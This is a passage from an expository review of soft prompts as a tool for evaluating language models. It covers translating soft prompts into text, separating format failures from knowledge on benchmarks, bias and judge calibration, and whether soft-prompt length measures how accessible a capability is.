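The continuation is often a description of the task. For a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions. The descriptions also showed some of the accidental patterns the soft prompts had learned. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, certain words happen to occur with certain answers. When such words appeared in a description,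 the model's predictions tended towards the matching answer.

A text that describes a task may not work as well as the soft prompt trained for it, and Ramati and colleagues don't offer their descriptions as replacements. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* measures how much performance is lost when text replaces the soft prompt. The researchers trained soft prompts of 20 vectors on several hundred language tasks, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to turn each soft prompt into written instructions for its task. They scored outputs from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the reference answers. On tasks the translator hadn't seen, the soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translated texts 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's texts kept 13% of it.

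Poor translation explains only a small part of this loss, because the original human-written instructions did little better than the translations, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat them. The instructions describe the task, but a soft prompt can also learn the exact form of the expected answers, which raises a score based on overlap. A text prompt might still reach 0.70, since the experiment didn't use a method such as GEPA to search for better ones.

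In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) built a test in which they knew the best text prompt. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue number sequences. The numbers have no visible connection to cats, but the instruction slightly changes how probable each one is. They then searched for the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) that would make the same model most likely to produce those numbers.

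They proved that the best answer is the original instruction. For any prompt *s*, the expected loss is

L(s) = H + D(s)

where H is the entropy of the responses under the original instruction, which doesn't depend on *s*. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities under *s* differ from those under the original. It is never negative, and for the original instruction it is zero. The same reasoning applies to soft prompts, because it uses only the probabilities that a prompt leads to. So in this test the best soft prompt can't beat the best text prompt in expectation, and any advantage of working with vectors must come from easier search. (The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, which the experiment only approximates.)

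The loss was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the original instruction. Hu and colleagues ran seven methods that search for text without first training a soft prompt, 20 times each across four animals. None produced a prompt that named the animal. The best method reached a loss of 0.452, with gibberish prompts. OPRO, in which a language model proposes new prompts given the scores of earlier ones, produced readable prompts, but its average loss of 0.551 was worse than using no system prompt.

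The paper's own method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt and builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. The resulting texts had an average loss of 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. SALVE achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement in loss, compared with 63% for the best of the other seven methods.

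This was a deliberately hard case. When the training responses openly followed an instruction, several of the ordinary searches found prompts related to it. But the result shows well-known search methods can miss a good text prompt, even a short and simple one.

### Comparisons with recent text searches

Few studies have compared soft prompts with recent text searches on the same large model. The most direct comparison is in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The model has to find objects in 20 kinds of images, including aerial photographs and medical scans, with ten labelled images of each kind for training. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the model's boxes match the objects' true positions.

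| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names plus handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| GEPA | 11.6 |
| DetPO, a text search made for this task | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt put into words | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt | 14.2 |

The soft prompts improved on the bare names by 3.4 points, twice as much as DetPO did. They had only one to three vectors, while the optimised texts ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The inclusion argument doesn't cover such unequal lengths, so it doesn't guarantee this lead. The lead isn't secure, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 20% to 28%. DetPO also scored higher on industrial images, 9.9 against 8.7.

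The soft prompts contributed little to the text version. To produce it, the researchers had the model describe the training images with the soft prompt in place, then summarise the descriptions as an instruction. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, only 0.3 lower.

The study also shows both gaps in the inclusion argument. On one set of images, the model scored 27.6 with no soft prompt and 5.9 with a trained prompt of eight vectors. Eight vectors that barely affected the model's output would have scored far higher, but training didn't find them. With a second model, Gemma-4-12B, the researchers set aside some of the labelled images to choose the settings for each soft prompt. On those images, the chosen prompts beat their controls by an average of 11.0 points. On the test images, they beat the model without a soft prompt by an average of only 0.8 points, and they lowered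 its score on three of the eight sets in that average. With so few images to choose on, the best score among many training runs is largely due to luck.

A lower loss didn't always come with a better detection score. One way of choosing the starting values gave the lowest validation loss on every set of images, but the best or joint best detection score on only two of them. The inclusion argument is about the loss, so even a perfect optimiser wouldn't guarantee the highest score on a test that measures something else.

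Other evidence favours text, including the fairness study described earlier. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) found that optimising text prompts was more stable than prefix tuning when the model's weights were trained at the same time. That result is less relevant to evaluators, who keep the model frozen. It is still unclear what would happen with the strongest current models, which are much larger than those in the detection study.

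A very short text can also have a large effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, set the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". These raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

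Wang and colleagues searched for these tokens without an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems with every opening, and chose the opening whose responses agreed most on the final answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 tested. "Okay" probably works because it began 83% of the synthetic examples of worked reasoning in one late stage of training.

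Wang and colleagues didn't train soft prompts, so we don't know how much two trained vectors in the same position would add. By the inclusion argument, the best pair of vectors would fit the training data at least as well as any two tokens. But soft prompts usually go before the question, and these tokens come after it, so a soft prompt in the usual position might not match them. An evaluator who compared a soft prompt only with the plain question could easily credit the vectors with a gain that two ordinary tokens would also produce.

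## What do soft prompts recover on standard benchmarks?

On standard benchmarks, soft prompts mostly recover points that a model lost by answering in the wrong form. The main evidence comes from Erkan and colleagues, who tested seven models on seven datasets in June 2026. They trained soft prompts of ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from a benchmark's training split, then scored the model on the test split. They compared these with a zero-shot text prompt, which was a basic prompt followed by the question, and a few-shot text prompt, which added three solved examples.

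### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Many benchmarks score by exact match, so a response earns a point only if it gives the right answer in the required form. Let K be the share of questions for which the model produces the right answer in any form, and F the share of those right answers that also have the required form. Then

exact-match score = K × F

Suppose model A has K = 60% and F = 10%, while model B has K = 50% and F = 90%. Their scores are 6% and 45%, so B looks far better although A gets more answers right. If a soft prompt raised F to 95% for both, the scores would be 57% and 47.5%, and A would score higher.

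According to Erkan's blog post, the group measured knowledge and format separately. Knowledge accuracy corresponds roughly to K. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers checked whether the model gave the right option the highest probability. For open questions, a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. Format-following accuracy ignores whether the answer is right. Multiple-choice responses had to match one of the listed options exactly, and Qwen3-32B judged the format of responses to open questions. The researchers designed the judge's instructions using examples that people had checked.

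The seashell problem shows how the two measures can give different results. The base model reached 16 but kept writing and ended with a wrong answer. Its response passes for knowledge, fails for format and scores zero by exact match. With a soft prompt, the model did the same three calculations, wrote "#### 16" and stopped. It also put the calculations in double angle brackets, as GSM8K's own solutions do, so the soft prompt had conveyed more of the dataset's style than the scoring rule required.

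Other researchers have run into the same problem without using soft prompts. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200. Spot checks found step-by-step reasoning that reached the correct answer, but on 167 of the tasks the scoring program looked for a final "ANSWER:" line, which the model didn't consistently write. Post-trained models can fail this way too. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that in one setting, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters broke the required format in 65% of its outputs, and one with 122 billion did so in 42%. The most common error was labeling the answers "result" or "data" instead of the required "answers". A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters always followed the format. How often a model broke the format had little to do with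 how good its answers were.

Knowledge and format are sometimes hard to separate. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard mathematics problems. The models scored 89.3% and 88.7% when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow a strict format. A demanding format may interfere with reasoning, which would lower K as well as F.

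### What ten vectors changed

During soft-prompt training, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Format-following levelled off after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks, where the model only had to copy an option with its letter. Open questions required more demanding formats, such as the hash signs, short phrases for trivia, or LaTeX for mathematics. These took about 80 steps, so Erkan and colleagues settled on that number. Post-trained models gained too, because they also sometimes wrote too much or missed the format.

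The judge found about as many right answers before training as after it, so by the group's own measures the soft prompts recovered lost points but no hidden ability. Erkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors taught the model nothing new about the subject matter, which is what they wanted. But it also means that an evaluator with a tolerant judge could have got much the same figure without training anything. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* uses this kind of approach, with a language model extracting the answers.

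A soft prompt still has practical advantages over a tolerant judge. It makes the benchmark's ordinary scoring rule work again, and it gets the model to give one answer and stop. Erkan argues that free-form responses often contain several answers or an ambiguous one, which makes any method of extracting the answer unreliable.

That argument also casts some doubt on the flat knowledge curve. A judge that looks for the right answer anywhere in a response would give credit for the 16 in the seashell example despite the 8 that follows. It would presumably also give credit if the model answered 8 first and 16 second. An untuned model that keeps repeating the question therefore gets several attempts, while a tuned model gets one. Suppose an untuned model is right on its first attempt for 50% of questions and gives the right answer only on a later attempt for another 5%. If training raised its first-attempt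 accuracy to 55% and stopped it from making further attempts, measured knowledge accuracy would stay at 55%, hiding the five-point improvement.

The multiple-choice measure ranks options by probability, so the model doesn't need to format its response correctly. But the measure can also underrate a model, as it did for Qwen3 on ARC-Challenge.

The text prompts in the comparison were also fairly weak. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives eight solved examples as the standard number for GSM8K. Erkan and colleagues used three and didn't optimise the text prompts, while the soft prompt learned from about 640 examples. A slightly better scoring rule would also have helped. In the seashell example, taking the last number before the question repeats gives 16. The experiment shows that soft prompts beat ordinary prompting under strict scoring, but not how much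 of the gain a good text prompt could match.

### Predicting which base model will turn out best

Erkan and colleagues wanted to know whether a base model's score predicts how good the model will be after post-training. Aleph Alpha, the German company that published Erkan's post, has a direct use for such predictions because it builds language models. In October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026) that the company had released a new model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry. Replications by other groups would be valuable because of the company's interest in such a test, though that interest doesn't make the results wrong.

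To compare two rankings, the researchers counted how many swaps of neighbouring models it takes to turn one into the other. If the base models rank A, B, C, D and their post-trained versions rank B, A, D, C, the distance is two: swap A with B, then C with D. The number of swaps always equals the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. For *n* models it can be at most

n(n − 1) / 2

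and two unrelated rankings will differ by half of that on average. With seven models, the maximum is 21 and the average for unrelated rankings is 10.5.

In one comparison without soft prompts, the distance was about 11, which is no better than a random order if the ranking covered all seven models. The base models had scored near zero on most datasets, which left little to rank them by, and Ministral-14B came last. Erkan warns that where text prompts seemed to predict the order better, this was largely an accident, because the sorting program put models with tied scores near zero in alphabetical order.

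Soft-prompted base models predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably and came closest to their post-trained versions in score. This is consistent with format failures having hidden real differences between the models. However, a ranking based on near-zero scores is easy to beat, and with seven models a few pairs can change the result considerably. A laboratory's own candidates may differ only in their mix of training data, so they are probably closer together than published models such as Ministral-14B and harder to rank.

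*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), a larger study, found a similar benefit from fine-tuning models before testing them. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better after fine-tuning. For base models, even perplexity before fine-tuning, which measures how badly a model predicts text, helped predict performance afterwards. These results make it more plausible that giving every model the same preparation leads to better comparisons. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and the study describes its scores as measures of a model's potential, so a stable ranking can reflect what models are able to learn as well as what they already know.

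### What better text prompts recover

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to raise models' scores on standard benchmarks using text prompts alone. They worked with HELM, a widely used system that runs many models through the same tests, usually with one fixed prompt for all of them. They replaced that prompt with prompts from DSPy, a toolkit that uses a program to adjust the instruction and the solved examples in a prompt.

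They tested six post-trained models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt:

1. HELM's usual prompt, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning.
2. The same instruction in DSPy's layout.
3. That layout with a request to reason step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting.
4. Chain-of-thought prompting with up to three solved examples. A program called BFRS ran the model on training questions, kept responses that scored well, and tried out random sets of them as examples.
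5. A prompt from MIPROv2, which searched over instructions and examples together.

The two search programs chose among prompts using a validation set, without access to the test questions. The table gives each model's average score over the seven benchmarks, in per cent. The last column uses the kind of prompt with the highest average for each model. This slightly overstates the gains because the choice relies on test scores.

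| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The best prompts raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model had its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. The first version of the paper, *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, covered only four models and reported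 an average gain of 4 points and changes in order on three benchmarks.

The third example is MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patients' notes. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. With the best prompts, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%. This final difference is far too small to show which model is better, as is the one on MMLU-Pro. But an evaluator who used only HELM's prompt would have reported a 13-point gap on MedCalc-Bench that mostly came from the prompt.

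Nearly all of the average gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, HELM's prompt scored 60.5% and DSPy's layout 61.4%. Adding the request to reason raised the score to 66.2%, and the two search programs only reached 66.3%. The chain-of-thought prompt was 164 tokens longer than HELM's, while the optimised prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer on average.

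So these models seem to have lost more points from a lack of reasoning than from poor formatting, unlike Erkan's base models, which lost points mainly because of formatting. There were exceptions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DSPy's layout alone raised Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8%. On GSM8K, the same change lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash from 84.0% to 77.3%.

Optimised prompts could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt, compared with 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with plain chain-of-thought. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation examples for that benchmark, well below the roughly 200 it is meant to have. Aali and colleagues also ran each search only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results vary with the random seed.

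We can't tell from these two studies whether soft prompts or optimised text recover more on standard benchmarks. Erkan and colleagues did not test optimised text, and Aali and colleagues did not test soft prompts, which they couldn't have trained for closed models such as GPT-4o. A useful next experiment would run BFRS or MIPROv2 on the base models used for the soft prompts, with the same 640 training examples. BFRS could use three solved examples, like the few-shot prompt that did badly, but choose them by how well they work.

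Until then, evaluators need to report how they got a benchmark score. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, argues that asking how two models compare on GSM8K with text prompts is too vague unless one names the prompting program and the method that optimised it. For a soft prompt, the equivalent details are its length, its training data and the number of training steps.

### Measuring bias and adjusting model judges

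Researchers have also used soft prompts on tests where the interest lies in how a model judges a text. Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, trained prompts of eight vectors to make models label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then tested the models on simple sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as "I identify as" followed by a word for a sexuality. For each group, they calculated

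gap = the group's false-positive rate − the average rate over all groups

Here a false positive is a positive or neutral sentence that the model labels negative. A gap above zero means the model makes this mistake more often for that group. Most of the eight models had a significantly raised false positive rate for sentences about gay people, whichever of the two datasets the prompts were trained on.

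The results for age depended more on the training data. With one dataset, these mistakes tended to be more common in sentences about old people, while with the other they tended to be slightly less common. Training the prompt keeps the evaluator's choice of words out of the test, but it introduces any biases in the training examples. An evaluator should therefore train on more than one dataset, as Tian and colleagues did, and trust only the patterns that appear with all of them.

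*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, November 2026) used soft prompts to make models grade chatbot responses more as people do. The models rated an online shopping assistant's responses from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. For each model and quality, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 32 vectors on up to 9,615 rated responses and tested it on 1,941 others. They measured agreement with human ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The soft prompts improved agreement in all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities.

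With a short set of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B could tell toxic responses from harmless ones but tended to use the rating scale backwards. Its toxicity ratings had an alpha of −0.539, and reversing them raised this to 0.391. The soft prompt brought alpha to about 0.75. The longer written guidelines that the human raters had used brought it to 0.644 without any training, which is more than nine tenths of the soft prompt's improvement. These guidelines didn't always help with bias and personalisation, and the soft prompts beat them throughout.

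Janusko and colleagues also tested random, untrained vectors. These sometimes helped models that had been giving nearly every response the same rating, perhaps only by disrupting this pattern, but trained vectors did better in nearly every case. On a separate collection of toxic and harmless texts, the trained prompts improved all four models, though the best alpha was only 0.619. The trained vectors had therefore learned something about toxicity in general as well as the habits of one group of raters. The researchers say their experiments can't separate the two or show whether the soft prompts added information or reorganised what the models already had.

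## Can the length of a soft prompt measure how accessible a capability is?

The length of a soft prompt can measure accessibility only roughly, and only when the model and the training settings stay the same. The idea comes from Nordby, who first posted it in February 2024 and called the measure conditional distance. If one trained vector is enough to make a model do a task, the ability is easy to access. If the model needs hundreds, the ability is hard to access, and people are unlikely to find it by chance. If no number of vectors is enough, there may be no input that elicits the ability.

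A language model's prediction depends on all the text before it, so each extra token further conditions what comes next. Ordinary token embeddings suit text prediction in general and carry little information about any particular task. Training a soft prompt packs as much useful information as possible into each vector, so the number of vectors still needed should reflect how much information the prompt must supply.

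### The two formulas

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of the frozen model M on task D with a trained soft prompt of *n* vectors. For a target loss T, the conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

or the smallest number of vectors that reaches the target. Many tasks have no obvious target, so Nordby mostly uses the saturation point, where one more vector stops making a meaningful difference:

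S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. The formula in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, L(n + 1) − L(n) ≤ ε, but the version above is clearly the intended one. The paper's difference is negative whenever the loss falls, so its condition would hold trivially at the start of any improving curve.

### Nordby's experiments

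Nordby used three small models from the open Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The soft prompts had 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 vectors, and up to 1,024 for chess. Because Nordby tested only some lengths, the results give only a range for a conditional distance.

Some tasks depend on conditions that change from one example to the next, such as the ratings of two chess players. For these, Nordby used gradient descent to train a small network for each position in the soft prompt, while the language model stayed frozen. Each network turns the two ratings into 128 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function, and turns the result into a vector as long as one of the model's embeddings. The networks learn from games at every skill level, and an evaluator can then request strong play by entering high ratings. Nordby didn't test whether writing the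 ratings as text would have worked as well.

The smallest Pythia model has embeddings of 512 numbers, so each of these networks has about 66,000 trainable weights. A chess prompt of 1,024 vectors needs about 68 million, nearly as many as the language model itself has. The chess results therefore aren't strictly comparable with those for ordinary soft prompts, even though the model still receives only 1,024 vectors for any one pair of ratings.

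The table shows the loss on held-out data. "Text" is ordinary text prediction on the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models.

| Vectors | Text, 410M | Repeat 1 token, 410M | Repeat 9 tokens, 410M | TinyLlama base | TinyLlama chat | Chess, 70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.64 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 1.55 |
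| 16 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.557 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.0023 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 1.11 |
| 256 | – | – | – | – | – | 1.01 |
| 512 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.995 |

Nordby expected no gain on text prediction, because pre-training had already optimised the models for that task, and found none. On a different collection of web text, 64 vectors lowered the loss by at most 0.02. A large gain would have been a warning that a model could predict text better than it normally did.

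In the repetition task, the model had to break off from an ordinary passage and keep repeating a set phrase. With one vector, the 410-million-parameter model typically gave the right token a probability of about 85% for a one-token phrase, but only 6% for the nine-token phrase "the great and terrible meowster jones". If the target loss is 0.1, the conditional distance is between 2 and 4 vectors for the short phrase and between 17 and 64 for the long one. The smallest model needed four vectors for single-token repetition. With one, its loss was 1.81, which corresponds to a probability of about 16%. Nordby's claim in the forum post that one vector is enough for this task even in small models is therefore too strong for that model.

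For the third task, Nordby tried to undo TinyLlama's chat training by training a soft prompt on ordinary web text. With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss fell from 2.3342 to 2.2935, which is lower than the base model's 2.3097. But part of that gain came from adapting to the web text, and the base model also improved, to 2.2848, with 64 vectors of its own. The gap between the two models therefore shrank by nearly two thirds, from 0.0245 to 0.0087. The prompted chat model still wrote far more dialogue than the base model, but its manner had changed. The original chat model gave friendly advice about a cat, while the prompted one wrote "I'm not interested in your cat." Nordby takes the result as further evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow, though it is a small effect in one small model.

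On chess, the smallest model's loss fell from 2.99 to 0.994 with 512 vectors. The 160-million-parameter model reached 0.910 with 1,024 vectors but struggled to produce valid moves. One sample had nearly correct notation but illegal moves, and many others drifted into text unlike chess, such as a mix of kanji. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant chess ability, only some mechanisms that training could repurpose to imitate features such as the format of the moves. An evaluator of chess ability should therefore set the target as a share of legal or good moves. By that standard, even 1,024 vectors may be too few, although the loss curve had nearly flattened.

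### How training affects the count

The saturation point depends heavily on ε. For the smallest model on chess, the average gain per added vector was 0.02 between 4 and 16 vectors, 0.004 between 16 and 64, 0.0005 between 64 and 256, and 0.00006 between 256 and 512. An ε of 0.01 would put saturation near 16 vectors, 0.001 near 64, and 0.0001 near 256. Nordby puts it at around 512, judging from the losses.

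The formula also accounts only for the effect of adding one more vector. Both versions of TinyLlama got worse with one vector but better with four, so if the count starts from zero, even the corrected formula puts saturation at zero for both. Looking at the whole curve of performance against prompt length is safer.

The curve may be misleading if training stopped too soon. Nordby gave every length the same number of steps on a given task, though longer prompts can take longer to train, so a flat stretch may mean only that the long prompts needed more training. On a pathfinding task, 16 vectors did better than 64 in two of the three models, and Nordby suspects that training stopped too early. Unstable training can also make the curve misleading. With 16 vectors, the largest Pythia model had a loss of 1.40 on a five-token phrase but only 0.557 on a nine-token phrase, which should be harder.

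More training can greatly reduce the number of vectors a soft prompt needs. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted the vectors needed to make models with 7 or 8 billion parameters produce particular answers. Whenever training failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. With at most 3,000 training steps per attempt, the average number needed ranged from about 3 to 6.5. With up to 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

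Even with a fixed training budget, the best length can depend on where the vectors sit in the input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tried up to eight vectors on several sets of images. On lacrosse pictures, one vector did best, and eight scored less than half as much. On aerial pictures of airports, the vectors sat between the image and the text. Longer prompts lowered the score when the image came first, but when the text came first, the score kept rising up to eight vectors. An evaluator who tried only one order could misjudge how many vectors the task needs.

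*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* reports that soft prompts transferred from one model to another classify text most accurately with 50, 100 or 200 vectors, depending on the dataset. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found no significant correlation between prompt length and final performance on three tasks. On tasks like these, an evaluator can't tell which ability is more accessible by counting vectors.

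Nordby acknowledges most of these problems, and adds that a very long prompt works only if the model can attend accurately to all of its vectors, and that a mismatch between datasets can make results hard to interpret. The obvious remedy is to train several prompts at each length and keep the best, but Nordby didn't have the computing power. Even then, the count would be an upper estimate, since a better optimiser might need fewer vectors.

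### The missing text prompt

With zero vectors, Nordby's models received no instruction. In the repetition task, nothing in the input indicated that a passage on another subject would be followed by "meowster jones". Their losses of 13 to 24 therefore result from the missing request and don't show that the ability was hard to reach. Language models often contain circuits for continuing repeated patterns, so writing the phrase out two or three times might have worked as well as the vectors.

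Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measure distance in text tokens instead. In *What's the Magic Word?*, they call an output reachable if some text prompt of at most *k* tokens makes the model produce it. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction ε of the outputs are unreachable. They searched for prompts to put in front of Wikipedia passages, and with ten tokens or fewer they could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. Some of the tokens the model had rated least likely became its top choice with prompts of four tokens or fewer, so a short distance doesn't show that the model was at all inclined to produce the output.

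*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) tests whether a model has memorised a passage by finding the shortest text prompt that makes the model output it exactly, then comparing the prompt's length with the passage's. It also suggests comparing the result with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the same passage, since such a program can't have memorised it. Conditional distance has no comparable baseline. A distance of four vectors is hard to interpret without knowing how many would be enough for a behaviour the model had never learned.

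### How much one vector can hold

A single trained vector can make a model reproduce a long text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per text while keeping the model frozen. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens at each step. One vector was enough for 80 tokens in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 96 in the 410-million-parameter one and 1,568 in Llama-3.1-8B. One vector could also make the Llama model reproduce 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Nordby calls a behaviour "natural" to a model if one vector brings it out, but that definition would include reciting a list of random words, which doesn't seem natural to any model.

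This also casts doubt on the repetition results. If one vector can make the 410-million-parameter model reproduce 96 tokens, storing only nine shouldn't have been the obstacle. Nordby's task was harder in other ways, because the same vector had to work after any passage and keep repeating the phrase. Still, the need for more vectors may partly reflect how hard it was to train one vector to do this.

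No later study seems to have applied conditional distance under that name, but Chen and colleagues ran similar experiments. They examined unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model. If unlearning works, the removed information should take more vectors to bring out. One test used questions about invented writers, whom the original models could not have encountered. The original Llama 2 model needed 3.07 vectors on average. A version trained on the invented facts needed 2.95, and versions that then underwent unlearning needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector could even bring out a string of 150 random characters.

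So the number of vectors can't show whether a model knows a particular fact. This weakens Nordby's proposal less, because Chen and colleagues trained each prompt on the answer it was meant to elicit, while Nordby scored chess and pathfinding on fresh examples, where stored answers would help little. It is still unclear whether the number of vectors can distinguish skills a model has from skills it lacks.

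For reproducing a fixed text, the count does behave in an orderly way. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, call a text accessible with length *m* if some soft prompt of *m* vectors makes the model write it exactly. Suppose each vector has *d* numbers, the embeddings lie within a radius *r*, and the model can't register differences smaller than δ. They prove that prompts of *m* vectors can then lead to at most

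(1 + 2r/δ)^(dm)

different texts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of *n* tokens, so some of them must be out of reach once

n > m × d ln(1 + 2r/δ) / ln V

The limit on length grows in proportion to the number of vectors. In experiments with one to five vectors, the length at which half the attempts succeeded also grew almost exactly in proportion, but it was only about a twentieth to an eighth of the limit. Under a further assumption about the model's precision, Meyer and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts can't be produced by any prompt, however long. Some outputs are therefore out of reach of every input, as Nordby supposed, but the proof doesn't identify any skill that no prompt can elicit.

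### Measuring in bits instead

Soft prompt lengths are also hard to compare across models, because a vector can carry more information in one model than in another. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much one vector reduced a model's uncertainty about a passage from a book. The reduction averaged about 2,120 bits in Llama-3.2-1B and 4,866 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. A behaviour that took 4,000 bits to specify would therefore need two vectors in the smaller model and one in the larger, even if it were equally accessible in both.

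Two more recent measures involve fine-tuning rather than counting vectors. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts how many randomly chosen parameters have to change. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* uses excess description length, an estimate of how many bits of generalisable information a model takes in during training. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a similar level.

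*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the theory behind this measure. It points out that accuracy and loss can improve with more data whether training draws on an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one, so the curves alone don't cleanly separate the two cases. The same objection applies to Nordby's curves, which show only how far the loss falls. The calculation starts from the losses recorded during training, so an evaluator could probably adapt it to soft prompts without changing the model's weights.

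## Do soft prompts help smaller or larger models more?

Smaller models sometimes gain more from a soft prompt, while larger ones have usually come closer to the results of fine-tuning and needed fewer vectors. These are three separate measurements that people often confuse. Suppose a small model scores 40 with a plain prompt, 60 with a soft prompt and 70 after fine-tuning, while a large model scores 80, 88 and 89. The soft prompt adds 20 points for the small model and 8 for the large one, but it leaves the small model 10 points short of fine-tuning and the large one 1 point short. Someone could use these scores to argue either that soft prompts help small models more or that they work better in large ones.

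An evaluator mostly cares about the gain, because it shows how much a plain prompt would have underestimated the model's ability, but the best-known experiments measured the other two.

### How close soft prompts come to fine-tuning

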